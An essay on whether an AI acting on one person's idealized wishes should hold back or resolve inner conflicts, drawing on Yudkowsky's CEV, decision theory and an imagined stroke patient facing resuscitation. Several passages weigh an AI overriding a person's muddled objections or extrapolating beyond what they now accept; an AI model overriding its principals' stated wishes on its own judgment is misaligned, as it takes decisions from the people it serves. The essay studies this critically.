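# Conflict within one person's idealized wishes: should an AI hold back or resolve it?

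## What it means to act on a person's idealized wishes

Some proposals in AI safety would have an AI act on a person's idealized wishes, meaning what the person would want with more knowledge, better thinking and the character they wish they had, even where that differs from what they ask for today. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI safety, called such a will an extrapolated volition. His proposal, known as CEV, was that a very powerful AI should act on the extrapolated wishes of humankind where they agree. But even the improved version of a single person may want two things that cannot both happen. Such a conflict might weaken the AI's warrant (whatever entitles it to act on the person's behalf), or it might be one more problem for the AI to solve for the person before acting. This report is about conflict within one person; disagreement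 between people raises other problems, of fairness and voting.

Doctors already face a version of this problem when a patient can no longer decide about treatment and a surrogate, often a relative, tries to decide as the patient would have. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend a plan to help the surrogate with a language model that learns from the patient's own data, making it a kind of simulation of the patient. They have not finished building it, but they report that a similar prototype by other researchers reached up to 70.6 percent accuracy, which matches or exceeds typical estimates for human surrogates.

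Suppose a system of this kind, well beyond anything now planned, has to answer on behalf of a woman who has had a severe stroke. Her doctors need to know whether to attempt resuscitation if her heart stops. Before the stroke, she wanted as many years with her grandchildren as possible and never to become a burden on her daughter. The system adds what she did not know about her prognosis, the cost of her care, and how her daughter really feels about providing it, then models her thinking the matter over for years. After all that thought, she wants resuscitation and also wants the doctors to let her go, and neither wish looks like a mistake that more information would correct.

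In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people aged 40 or over to train an AI agent as their proxy for resuscitation decisions. Participants picked goals from a list of seven common ones, such as prolonging life, avoiding suffering and not being a burden, and then decided for or against resuscitation in five imagined situations. Nine of the 15 revised a stated preference during the study. Participants agreed with the agent's recommendation in 65 of the 75 decisions, but in nine of those 65 they had first chosen the opposite and changed their minds after the agent disagreed. So people's wishes about resuscitation can change, and an AI can change them. The study does not test the harder supposition in the stroke case, that a conflict could outlast full information and long reflection, because no participant had full information or reflected for long.

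### Decision and volition

In Yudkowsky's first, deliberately trivial example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B. A helper who knows where the diamond is and gives him box A follows his request without helping him.

Yudkowsky describes what went wrong in four ways. First, Fred will be disappointed when he opens the box. Second, a good forecaster could predict that Fred will regret taking A and would not regret taking B. Third, Fred wanted the box with the diamond, and "box A" was only his guess at which one that was. Fourth, he would have chosen B had he known the one relevant fact. All four descriptions agree in Fred's case, which is why it seems so obvious what he wants. But they depend on different facts, and the second works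 only because Fred has an option he would not regret, which the woman in the hospital may not have.

Knowing Fred's volition also doesn't settle what the helper should do. The helper could advise Fred to change his request, open both boxes and let him look, hand him box B, quietly move the diamond into box A, or let him make the mistake and learn from it. Some of these options respect Fred more than others, and the choice among them depends on what the helper is justified in doing.

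Developers now want working systems to make something like this distinction. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic's AI model Claude should behave, Askell and Carlsmith reject "naive instruction-following" as an account of helpfulness and ask Claude to care about people's "deep interests and intentions". OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from December 2026, describes personal agents that look for ways to help before the user asks. In one example, the agent notices that a television the user bought has dropped in price, checks the shop's policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Such an agent starts from an estimate of what the user would want and gets the user's decision later, if at all.

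### What extrapolation changes

No one can observe a person's volition directly, so an AI would need a procedure for working it out, which Yudkowsky calls a dynamic. It takes in knowledge about the person (at the limit, a complete readout of the brain) and about the world, and it outputs what the person would want. Calling a procedure a dynamic doesn't show that its output is right. Yudkowsky gives the example of a program that imagines a person, Fred, replaced by a potted plant and interprets the waving of its leaves. One could give that program the same name, but Fred would presumably object to it. Whether the result is still Fred's volition depends on which changes the procedure makes to him, and the 2004 essay names four.

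The first is that he "knew more", as in the diamond case, where correcting a false belief changes the choice. The second, "thought faster", also covers thinking better. For example, someone might plan to fetch a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks, but with another week's thought would see and prefer a way that uses three ropes and a teddy bear.

The third change, that we "were more the people we wished we were", goes further because it alters a person's character as well as their information. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred decides to kill a man called Steve, and says it is because Steve hurts people. An AI that could inspect Fred's mind finds that his real motive is hatred and the stated reason is a rationalization. But Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, a hope that would grow stronger over the years. If his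 hatred were reduced, as he hopes, he would reject the plan with horror. Yudkowsky concludes that the killing is not part of Fred's volition. Extrapolation settles this conflict within Fred only because he already has a view about which of his desires he would rather be without. If a person has no such view, or would defend both desires, this clause doesn't settle the conflict.

The last condition is that we "had grown up farther together". People form their wishes in company, so a model of someone who decided everything alone would describe a different person. The procedure therefore has to simulate human interaction too. Yudkowsky concedes that predicting this interaction in the real world is probably intractable, though he thinks no more so than predicting one individual.

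Under a further clause that governs the rest, the procedure should extrapolate people as they would wish it to. It must therefore establish whether Fred wants a given desire to count towards his volition before working out what that volition favours. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal, reduces the changes for a single person to three: more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and more self-knowledge with some added self-control. It describes the self-control as awkward because someone has to say which parts of a self should govern which others, and for a divided person that choice is most of the problem.

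### One person and humankind

CEV is a proposal about humankind, and Yudkowsky says the AI would estimate the volition of a population, not of an individual. He argues against starting with separate individual volitions because nobody could then rewrite the rules by which people interact, so any error in those rules would be permanent. A system that starts with a collective volition could still hand everything over to individual choice later, if people turned out to want that.

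Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) still starts from individual minds. He imagined modelling each mind in enough detail to approximate what would happen if the person gained new knowledge, thought for a year, or had fifty more years to grow up. If a mind modelled this way contradicts itself, the conflict exists before anyone compares that person with others. Yudkowsky calls this muddle, and his essay has rules for it. The CEV entry at LessWrong, a discussion site on rationality and AI, also notes that people often use the term for one person's idealized wishes, apart from any plan for humankind. A surrogate or a personal assistant deals only with that one person's volition.

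More recent work tends to accept CEV's move away from present wishes but doubt the rest of the proposal. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which counts CEV among its precursors, does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to a coherent endpoint. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI to people's aspirations rather than their flaws, objects that CEV is "volitional all the way down" because its test of correctness is still what people would want. The objection is stronger for a divided person. If her volition is the only standard and it is split, CEV has no other way to break the tie. *Position* instead proposes a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, which would restrain the woman's AI but would not settle whether the AI should have her resuscitated.

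### Preferences in formal terms

Decision theory has exact terms for some kinds of conflict. A preference relation records, for pairs of options, whether the person regards one as at least as good as the other. She prefers A to B if she regards A as at least as good as B, but not B as at least as good as A. She is indifferent if she regards each as at least as good as the other.

Suppose the woman recovers somewhat and could live at home (H), with her daughter (D), or in a nursing home (N). Her preferences are complete if, for any two of these options, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires, for example, that if she regards H as at least as good as D, and D as at least as good as N, she also regards H as at least as good as N.

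A utility function gives each option a number, such that she prefers one option to another exactly when its number is higher. If she prefers H to D, D to N and H to N, then u(H) = 3, u(D) = 2 and u(N) = 1 will serve. So will 100, 7 and 0, because only the order carries information. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) sets out, preferences have such a function only if they are both complete and transitive, and the example makes it easy to see why. If she preferred N to H instead, the numbers would have to satisfy

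u(H) > u(D) > u(N) > u(H),

and no number is greater than itself. If she had no view at all on H against D, any two numbers would still be equal or stand in some order, and would credit her with a comparison she has not made.

None of this rules out mixed feelings. She may prefer home for the independence and her daughter's house for the company, and still prefer home overall. Philosophers call preferences about one aspect of the options partial preferences, and an overall preference a total preference. Partial preferences conflict in nearly every hard choice, but if the person still has a total preference, an AI can act on it. The difficult cases are those where the person has no total preference or where their total preferences form a cycle.

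However, the formal terms miss some conflicts. A person might rank every option and still be divided about the ranking, which is closer to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt meant by ambivalence. The formal terms can also overstate conflict. Yudkowsky remarks that human psychology does not run on utility functions, so a person's failure to fit one may be partly due to the formalism.

### Spread and distance

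Spread, another difficulty in the 2004 essay, can resemble inner conflict but is distinct from it. Spread is unpredictability in what a person's extrapolated volition would be. For example, someone might have a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on facts that are random, unknown or too hard to compute, yet feel no conflict either way. In the woman's case, there would be spread if the model gave even odds that she would end up firmly for resuscitation or firmly against it, and conflict if every run ended with her wanting both to be resuscitated and not to be. An AI that saw only a final yes or no from each run, split evenly, could not tell spread from conflict.

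Distance is how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. Fred would accept the point about the diamond at once, but he would need years of education to appreciate other wishes and would find some incomprehensible. A very distant wish can still be unified, because distance is a gap between the present person and the extrapolated one, not a conflict within the extrapolated one. At least among humans, distance does affect whether acting on a wish is justified. Yudkowsky holds that a friend should not extrapolate past the point where the other would readily agree, because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of running each other's lives. He adds that different precautions apply to machines.

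### Holding back or resolving

If spread and distance are not at issue and the AI is confident that the woman's conflict is real, one answer is that it should hold back and leave things as they are. Its warrant to act for her depended on her wanting the act, and here she both wants it and rejects it. Yudkowsky, quoted on LessWrong, similarly says that an AI running on an extrapolated human should act only on the coherent parts of that person's volition. Where the volition could settle in several places, he says, the AI should keep acceptable options open and "not try to decide itself". The AI can hold back only where her wishes conflict. If her wishes about pain relief are consistent, for example, it can still act on them.

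The other answer is that the AI should resolve the conflict and act on the result. It could weigh the two wishes, apply a stated rule for repairing inconsistent preferences, or judge what would serve her best. Arbital leans toward this answer in its example of a person with circular preferences among pizza toppings. It lists several ways to feed such a person and counts refusing to deal with them as unhelpful. Asking the person, or waiting with a plan to act later, differs from both answers and may not be possible after a severe stroke.

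Holding back also leads to an outcome in the hospital. In one of the situations that Sim and colleagues presented to their participants, doctors would attempt resuscitation by default if the heart stopped. An AI that held back would therefore leave the woman to be resuscitated. An AI that resolved her conflict might arrive at the same treatment, but unlike the first AI, it would be claiming that this is what she wants on balance.

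## How the 2004 proposal treats a muddled wish

Muddle is Yudkowsky's measure of self-contradiction and inconsistency in what a person would want, including cases where the person will object whatever happens. In his example, you would not want a banana if you got one tomorrow, but if you didn't get one, you would complain indignantly that you had wanted it. An AI could predict both reactions perfectly, but those predictions would not settle whether it should give you the banana.

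In Yudkowsky's other example, Fred again thinks the diamond is in box A when it is in box B. This time he adamantly refuses to consider that he might be wrong or to discuss what should happen if he is. Yet he would be indignant and bewildered to open box A and find it empty. Yudkowsky calls Fred's volition on this problem muddled.

A person's wish can be muddled in what they want or in how they want others to interpret it. The wish for the banana reverses with the outcome, so no missing fact would settle whether to give it. Fred's wish for the diamond is steady, and one fact would normally settle which box to give him, but the wish conflicts with his refusal to let anyone correct his belief. Under the proposal, an AI must extrapolate people as they would wish, so it can't simply add the missing fact and ignore Fred's refusal.

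Muddle also applies to a particular question rather than to the whole person. Fred could be muddled about the boxes but clear about his dinner. Muddle comes in degrees, although Yudkowsky offers no way to measure it. He remarks that any given human is inconsistent under reflection and has parts they would change. If every inconsistency stopped the AI, it could help nobody. In the essay, muddle instead reduces the weight of a wish, and a large amount of it makes the AI stop.

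### A discount on wishes

In the 2004 essay, coherence is strong agreement among many people's extrapolated volitions, and the AI uses its influence to serve the goals on which those volitions cohere. A wish contributes more to coherence if strong emotion or a settled philosophy supports it, and less if it is muddled. Yudkowsky says that a strong, unmuddled preference of 10 percent of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference of 60 percent.

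For those two groups to balance, each person in the smaller one has to count six times as much as each person in the larger one. The example doesn't show how much of that factor comes from muddle, because the 60 percent also care less, and that difference could account for nearly all of it. Yudkowsky insists that the variables are quantitative, but he doesn't give a rule for combining them.

Applying the discount to one person means weighing wishes instead of people. The woman who has had a stroke wants to live for her grandchildren's sake and also wants the doctors to let her go. Each wish could be muddled to its own degree, or she could be muddled about resuscitation as a whole. The essay supports both readings. In the 60 percent example, a preference is muddled, while in the definition of coherence, a person's volition in some domain is muddled.

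If the muddle belongs to the question as a whole, the discount shrinks both her wishes in proportion. The stronger wish stays stronger, but the AI has less warrant to act on it. If each wish has its own muddle, the discount shrinks the less consistent wish more, so muddle helps decide which wish wins as well as weakening the AI's warrant. For example, if her wish to live is steady but her wish to be let go depends on who last visited her, the discount favours resuscitation.

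### A reason to stop

Muddle also contributes to what Yudkowsky calls chaos, as does spread. When the chaos in the system grows too high, an early-stage Friendly AI (his term for a powerful AI built to be safe and beneficial) leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or goes through a controlled shutdown, rather than guess. If humanity's volition is too chaotic to extrapolate, the whole attempt must fail "visibly and safely".

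The discount applies to each wish separately, and the AI continues with whatever weight remains. The halting rule stops the AI once total chaos passes a threshold, which the essay does not specify. Distance reduces a wish's weight but is not listed as adding to chaos. That makes sense if chaos is a sign that the extrapolation has gone wrong. A wish that would take years to explain may deserve little influence today, but the AI could still have extrapolated it correctly.

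In the questions and answers at the end of the essay, Yudkowsky also says that builders should not force an AI to answer a question if it discovers that its procedure for answering is inadequate. This is good engineering advice, but it fits the woman's case only loosely, because the procedure may have correctly found that she wants both things. If so, a programmer called in to help might find nothing to fix.

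The three responses would also have different effects in the hospital. Calling a programmer is a way of asking, but it asks a developer instead of the person whose wish is at stake. An AI that suspends itself might resume later, while one that shuts down leaves the doctors to act as they would have without it. An engineering precaution can't settle whether a conflict the AI fully understands is a reason to stop at all.

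### Why a no counts for more than a yes

The case for making something happen weakens faster with muddle, spread and distance than the case for preventing something does. Yudkowsky therefore wants the AI to be conservative about saying "yes" and to listen carefully for "no". In his example, there is an 80 percent probability that our distant future selves would attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can understand. That may be a poor reason to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that already exist.

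The essay gives no formula for this. The one below is invented for illustration and is not Yudkowsky's. Let s be the strength of a wish and m its muddle, each between 0 and 1, and let

weight of a yes = s × (1 − m)²

weight of a no = s × (1 − m)

For a strength of 0.8 and a muddle of 0.5, a yes has a weight of 0.8 × 0.5² = 0.2, and a no has a weight of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The two wishes are equally strong and equally muddled, but the no counts twice as much. The more muddled the two wishes are, the larger the factor by which the no outweighs the yes:

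| Muddle | Weight of a yes (strength 0.8) | Weight of a no (strength 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The square is arbitrary. Any rule on which a yes fades faster than a no would express the same idea.

The cheesecake example supports the asymmetry for spread and distance, the only two quantities Yudkowsky names when he draws the lesson from it. Only one sentence applies the asymmetry to muddle. His reason for giving a no more weight than a yes also fits muddle poorly. He wants our future selves to be able to warn us when we are about to do something we will predictably regret, but the person in the banana example will predictably complain whether or not they get the banana. The invented formula would have the AI withhold it, by 0.4 to 0.2, which would not prevent the complaint.

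The rule also needs a way to tell a yes from a no. For Yudkowsky, this depends on how much of the future the AI would be fixing. Ruling out a narrow slice of the possible futures takes less agreement than steering into one. This distinction is clear when there are thousands of possible futures but disappears when there are only two. If the woman's heart stops, the doctors will either attempt resuscitation or not, so ruling out one brings about the other.

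The wording of a wish doesn't settle whether it counts as a yes or a no either. "Do not resuscitate" sounds like a no, but where doctors attempt resuscitation by default, following it means changing what they would otherwise do, which makes it look more like a yes. At a muddle of 0.5, the invented formula would give her refusal twice as much weight under one description as under the other. An AI would need a reason to choose one description before it could use the asymmetry to decide anything.

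### When the objection is muddled

So far muddle has mostly made the AI more cautious. But Yudkowsky also says that muddled opposition loses strength, which can make the AI more willing to act. Suppose, using the same invented formula, that an unmuddled wish supports a plan with a weight of 0.3 and someone objects with a strength of 0.5. If the objection is clear, it keeps its full weight and blocks the plan. If its muddle is 0.5, its weight falls to 0.25 and the plan goes ahead, even though support for the plan hasn't grown.

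The same reasoning applies to Fred. He would object to receiving box B, but his objection is muddled, while his wish for a diamond is not. An AI that discounted the objection would hand him box B, and most people would probably accept that when only a diamond is at stake. The result is harder to accept in the hospital case. Suppose the woman, before her stroke, refused resuscitation on Monday for one reason and on Tuesday for a contradictory one. Her refusal would count for less because her reasons were inconsistent, even though she refused both times.

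Yudkowsky considers overriding muddled objections in a thought experiment about the motives behind CEV. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are building a powerful AI but fear their own mistakes, and asks what they would advise an atheist like him to do. He thinks they would want him to extrapolate people to medium distance, to views those people would now accept only after long education and argument. The programmers would want this even against "muddled short-distance opposition", because they expect that everyone extrapolated that far would accept Islam. He is looking for advice that people with opposite convictions could give each other.

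The advice depends on muddle changing as the extrapolation goes further. Someone who is confused about a question today might be clear about it after years of learning, and their present objection might then disappear. But further extrapolation also increases the distance from the present person, which makes the extrapolated self's approval count for less too. The essay doesn't say how to weigh a change in muddle against an increase in distance. Yudkowsky says only that a person's immediate decision counts for something, and that it may still be overridden if their future self would predictably be horrified by it.

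Yudkowsky allows a human helper much less than he allows the AI in the essay. If Fred says that he has heard the argument and still disagrees, Yudkowsky thinks that settles the matter for a human helper, and he makes no exception for muddled disagreement.

He says it should be easier to counter coherence than to create it, which gives objectors some protection, as does the slower discount on a no. In the example above, though, the objection still lost despite the slower discount, because the support on the other side was clear. The halting rule would help only if muddle in the objection raised the chaos of the whole system above the threshold, and one confused objection might not do that.

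### The limits Yudkowsky set

Yudkowsky introduces spread, muddle and distance as ad hoc quantities that more elegant principles will probably replace. Later in the essay, he also demotes the rules about coherence and influence. He writes that he had been confusing two purposes CEV could serve. It could be an initial dynamic, a starting procedure for working out what humankind would want to replace it with, or what he calls a Nice Place to Live, a set of arrangements that people would keep living under.

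Yudkowsky decided that the rules about coherence and influence belong to the Nice Place to Live. An initial dynamic that turned every balance of wishes into a compromise would be hard to replace, because large improvements on the programmers' first attempt would need too much agreement. He would accept compromises over rules, but not over the rules for making them. The weighing rules could still appear in the initial dynamic, but only if they did not create this inertia. He generally wants to keep such additions out of the initial dynamic because they are complex guesses that may be hard to remove later. He left the earlier version in the essay to show that he was still working on the problem, and added that he might scrap CEV entirely in 2005.

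So the 60 percent example and the asymmetry are weak evidence of what Yudkowsky thought an AI should do at the start. The evidence is stronger for the refusal to guess. It appears in the same part of the essay as the weighing rules, but he presents it as a key point about building a young AI and returns to it at the end. Asked how the procedure forces people's volitions to cohere, he answers that it doesn't, and that it might find nothing humanity can be said to want. He says that answering a different question to get a coherent result would defeat the project's purpose.

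In the 2004 proposal, Yudkowsky allows testing more than one plausible definition of "want", though he considers this dangerous. The search must be small, look only for coherence, and stop at a satisfactory result instead of the most coherent one. A person he calls the Last Judge should also check that the answer makes sense. His sample rule varies how far to extrapolate and permits two orders of evaluation. If neither works, the attempt fails.

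An AI acting for the woman could adapt this by extrapolating her further, or by changing the order in which it considers her wishes, and then stopping if she was still divided. A note in Arbital explains why the AI must limit how many changes it tries. If a project needed a dozen tries at defining CEV, the version that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden. Similarly, if the AI tries enough definitions of what the woman wants, one will probably make her look decided, whether or not she is.

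### The coherent parts of one person

These rules were written for a population. The remark that an AI should act only on the coherent parts of one person's volition comes from an online comment Yudkowsky made in August 2008. In that comment, Yudkowsky denied ever having said that extrapolating human morality gives a single outcome, and explained that the word "coherent" in the name doesn't mean that an extrapolated volition is necessarily coherent. An editor probably added the quotation to LessWrong's CEV entry in December 2023, since an edit that month added 411 characters, about the length of the quotation with its attribution.

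The remark is stricter than the discount in the 2004 essay. A discounted wish keeps some weight and can still prevail if little weighs against it. If the AI may act only on the coherent parts, a wish outside them cannot justify any action, however strongly the person feels it. Since muddle comes in degrees, someone would have to choose the cut-off between coherent and incoherent, which is not specified in the remark.

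The 2004 proposal may, however, deal better with muddled objections. The woman's wish for more years with her grandchildren makes sense on its own, and so does her wish not to burden her daughter. But if "coherent" means consistent with everything else she wants, neither wish gives the AI a coherent answer about resuscitation. Even if one wish were confused, the AI could not simply act on the other, because the two would still conflict. The remark is only three sentences long, though, and it could also mean that the AI should drop the confused wish and act on the clear one, in which case the old difficulty returns.

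In the rest of the remark, Yudkowsky has the AI keep options open if a person's volition could settle in several places. This is closer to spread than to muddle, since the person might end up entirely settled in any one of them. The 2004 essay already advised leaving options open where the course of humankind was unpredictable. The later remark covers both the unpredictable person and the self-contradictory person, and the AI doesn't choose for either of them.

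### What later accounts keep

Later accounts of CEV largely leave out muddle. The LessWrong entry, last edited in April 2026, includes the remark about coherent parts but doesn't mention muddle, spread or distance. In Arbital's passage on weighing wishes, as in the 60 percent example, a few people with a strong preference might counterbalance many with a weak one, but the passage no longer refers to muddle. Its own example, which doesn't consider how consistent anyone's preferences are, is that vegans should not need to seize control of the AI to protect animals, because most people would gain little from hurting animals and a small, strongly opposed group should be decisive.

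Arbital's sections on incoherence don't use the term either. According to these sections, the AI should ignore any places where people's volitions fail to cohere. If they fail to cohere everywhere, the designers have probably chosen a silly way of construing volition and should rethink it. In 2004, Yudkowsky was more open to the possibility that humankind really doesn't want anything coherent.

The 2004 essay would have had the AI give a muddled wish less weight and, if the chaos grew too high, stop and call a programmer. Arbital makes other suggestions for a single person with inconsistent tastes in pizza. One is to let them pick their own toppings and focus on making sure the pizza isn't poisonous, since they definitely prefer that, which is much the same as acting on the coherent parts of their wishes. Another is to work out what the person would ask for after learning that their preferences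 were inconsistent. If the answer varied wildly with how the AI explained the problem, the AI would fall back on a different method, such as giving them the topping they would enjoy most.

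## Circular wishes, self-frustrating wishes and options a person cannot rank

People with preference cycles and people with self-frustrating wishes are both muddled in Yudkowsky's sense, but they need different help. Someone whose tastes in pizza run in a circle has a preference cycle. Someone who will complain whether or not they get a banana has a self-frustrating wish, which reverses once someone grants it. A person can also find two options incomparable, meaning that they can't rank them and don't regard them as equally good.

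An AI would need a different test for each of these problems. To find a cycle, it would keep the person's circumstances fixed and ask which option they prefer in every pair among three or more options. To find a self-frustrating wish, it would ask which of two options the person would prefer after getting the first, and which they would prefer after getting the second. To find options the person cannot rank, it would take two options between which they have no preference, make one slightly better, and check whether they now prefer it.

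### Preference cycles

Suppose the woman choosing between home, her daughter's house and a nursing home has circular preferences: she prefers home to her daughter's house, her daughter's house to the nursing home, and the nursing home to home. Suppose also that she would pay £10 to act on any of these preferences. An agency that controls all three places can then take her money as follows:

1. She starts in the nursing home. The agency offers her a move to her daughter's house for £10, and she pays.
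2. It offers her a move home for another £10, and she pays again.
3. It offers her a place in the nursing home for another £10, and she pays a third time.

She is back where she started and £30 poorer, although she followed her own preferences at every step. The agency can then repeat the process. Philosophers call this a money pump.

The argument shows that someone with a cycle can't safely accept every trade they prefer, but they may avoid losing money by looking ahead. If the woman knows that exactly these three offers are coming, she can work out that she would accept the last one, so moving home would lead her to the nursing home. She prefers her daughter's house to that, so she pays once, moves in with her daughter and refuses the second offer. With other sequences of offers, some people who plan ahead can still lose money.

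The argument also doesn't show which preference is mistaken. Reversing any one of the three would break the circle, but each reversal puts a different option on top. Home would be best if she came to prefer it to the nursing home, the nursing home if she came to prefer it to her daughter's house, and her daughter's house if she came to prefer it to home. An AI that knew only that her preferences were circular would have a good reason not to keep moving her, but no reason to choose one place over another.

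In some cycles, no single step looks like an error. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man wearing a device that delivers an electric current. He is paid each time he turns it up one setting, but he can never turn it down. Each increase is too small to feel, so he always prefers the next setting and the money. But at the top setting he is in agony, and he would much rather be back at zero. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, argues that even if each step up is best by the man's own preferences, taking it isn't always what he ought to do. If that is right, an AI could serve him badly by granting each of his preferences as it comes up.

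A cycle can also arise from several considerations that are each perfectly consistent. Suppose three things matter to the woman, and each ranks the places differently:

| Consideration | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Home | Daughter's house | Nursing home |
| Company | Daughter's house | Nursing home | Home |
| Sparing her daughter | Nursing home | Home | Daughter's house |

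If she settles each pair by counting considerations, home beats her daughter's house, her daughter's house beats the nursing home, and the nursing home beats home, each by two to one. Committees can get circular results in the same way, even if every member votes consistently.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) suggests that something similar happens in AI. Seven language models chose repeatedly between pairs of options. In one task, the models chose which of two people a runaway car would hit. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

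Random slips can also produce circles, so the researchers tested whether slips could explain the results. If a model with a single ranking and some random noise chooses A over B 70 percent of the time and B over C 80 percent of the time, it should choose A over C at least 80 percent of the time. The models broke this rule by more than noise could explain, even when the researchers kept the question's wording and the order of the options fixed. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking did, although Chawla and colleagues don't claim the models literally contain such rankings.

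If a surrogate runs on a language model and its answers about where the woman wants to live go in a circle, the circle may come from the model instead of from her.

### Self-frustrating wishes

Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, gives a weightier case than the banana. You are thinking of getting married, and you know that if you marry you will prefer being single, while if you stay single you will prefer being married. The banana case has the same structure:

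| | View of having the banana | View of not having it |
|---|---|---|
| The self who gets it | Worse | Better |
| The self who doesn't | Better | Worse |

Each row describes a person you might become, and each of them prefers the outcome they didn't get. So whichever outcome you choose, the person who has to live with it will disapprove of the choice. Yet each of these people ranks the two outcomes consistently, so an AI has no inconsistent ranking to repair.

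The term comes from Hare and Hedden's *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions* (2015), which discusses a different source of instability, found in theories on which what you ought to do can depend on what you believe you will do. In an old example, a man must go to Aleppo or Damascus, and he knows that Death, a good forecaster, is waiting in whichever city Death expects him to visit. Once he believes he is going to one city, the other looks safer. He wants to avoid Death throughout, so an AI that knew where Death was waiting could tell him. In the banana case, the desire itself changes, and the AI may already know every relevant fact.

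Some wishes disappear when a person learns that they would reverse once fulfilled. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, imagines a bachelor who wants to be married only if he would still want it once he was. His wish would end if he learned that marriage would change his mind. But a bachelor who thinks marriage is sacred whatever anyone feels about it has no reason to give up his wish when he learns this.

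The banana table shows which outcome each self prefers, but not by how much. Suppose your regret would be 1 after getting the banana and 5 after not getting it. If both numbers are on the same scale, the AI has a case for giving you the banana, because you will regret either outcome but will regret getting it less. A self-frustrating wish can therefore still support a verdict about what the AI should do.

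Regret is a questionable basis for that verdict, though. It measures the gap between two outcomes as one self sees them, and leaves out how good that self finds the outcome they have. The same regrets could come from these numbers, where higher means better:

| | View of having the banana | View of not having it |
|---|---|---|
| The self who gets it | 2 | 3 |
| The self who doesn't | 15 | 10 |

The self who gets the banana regrets it by 3 − 2 = 1, and the self who goes without regrets it by 15 − 10 = 5. But going without leaves you at 10, while getting the banana leaves you at only 2. Bykvist's rule, which he proposes for whole lives, compares the 10 with the 2, so here it favours not giving you the banana. He argues that a life's value for you depends on your attitude to it while you live it, not on what you would think of it while living another. Any unpleasant feeling of regret should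 already have lowered your view of the life you lead, so subtracting it would count it twice.

Bykvist also objects that regret can depend on options nobody is offering. Suppose the self who gets the banana would value a mango at 12. Their regret, measured against the best thing they can think of, rises from 1 to 10. Under the regret rule, the AI would now have to withhold the banana, even though no mango is available and your feelings about bananas haven't changed.

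*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) gives an example that supports Bykvist here. One pill makes you love lemon sorbet and love dark chocolate ice cream even more. Another makes you hate lemon sorbet and hate the ice cream slightly less. You can have the first pill followed by sorbet, or the second followed by ice cream. Either way, you will prefer ice cream to sorbet, but the first option is obviously better, because you will love what you eat.

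Unlike Bykvist, Pettigrew also counts your present values. He compares your current self to the chief executive of a company, who must decide on behalf of your past and future selves as well. For each option, the current self takes a weighted average of how much the various selves would value that option if it were chosen. Suppose you now value getting the banana at 6 and not getting it at 4, and your two possible later selves have the values shown in the table. If your present self and your later self count equally, getting the banana scores (6 + 2) / 2 = 4 and going without scores (4 + 10) / 2 = 7, so the AI should withhold the banana. If your present self has more than 80 percent of the weight, getting the banana scores higher.

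Pettigrew would set the weights partly by how closely the selves are connected, for example through shared memories and values, or because one made sacrifices for the other. He concludes that self-frustrating choices pose no special problem. One of his characters, Cheragh, could write a novel that meets her present standards. Writing it would raise her standards until the book disappointed her, but if she doesn't write it, she will wish she had. Pettigrew thinks she should ask how much each self would value the life she actually gets, and ignore how that life compares with the other one.

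Pettigrew and Bykvist both need to compare how strongly different selves feel, which some philosophers think is impossible. Bykvist replies that people make such comparisons all the time, as when they say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. If only the resulting self's satisfaction counted, an AI that can shape people could meet that standard by making them easy to please. Bykvist tries to exclude this by counting only attitudes that are rational, autonomous and authentic, and the weight Pettigrew gives to present values also offers some protection.

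Asking each self which outcome is better can also create a circle even when no self has circular preferences. Suppose that at home the woman would rank the nursing home first, home second and her daughter's house last. At her daughter's house, she would rank home first, her daughter's house second and the nursing home last. In the nursing home, she would rank her daughter's house first, the nursing home second and home last. The self at home and the self at her daughter's house both prefer home to her daughter's house. Applied to the other two pairs, the same test ranks her daughter's house above the nursing home and the nursing home above home. Bykvist uses a case like this to argue against letting the selves vote on each other's lives.

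None of these rules is easy to apply to resuscitation. If the doctors resuscitate the woman, she may later say that they should have let her go, but if they don't, she won't be alive to object. An AI that tried to minimize regret would therefore have a reason to let people die. Bykvist avoids such cases by assuming that the lives he compares are equally long.

### Options a person can't rank

In Jean-Paul Sartre's example, a student has to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home to care for his elderly mother. Even with good estimates of what he could contribute and how much she would suffer, he finds neither option better. Philosophers use the small improvement test to check whether he considers them equal.

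Suppose the student learns that he would be slightly more useful to the Free French than he thought. He now finds joining slightly better than he did before. If joining had been exactly as good as staying, he would now prefer to join. But he is still torn. So the two options were not equal, and since he preferred neither, they are incomparable for him.

The woman's conflict over resuscitation probably has this structure. She can't have a preference cycle with only two options, and a self-frustrating wish requires a later self who objects to each outcome, which she wouldn't have if she died. An AI could run the small improvement test on its model of her by adding a few weeks to her prognosis. If she then clearly preferred resuscitation, her two wishes were nearly balanced, and the exact medical facts would matter a lot. If she was still divided, more precise estimates of her prognosis would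 probably not help.

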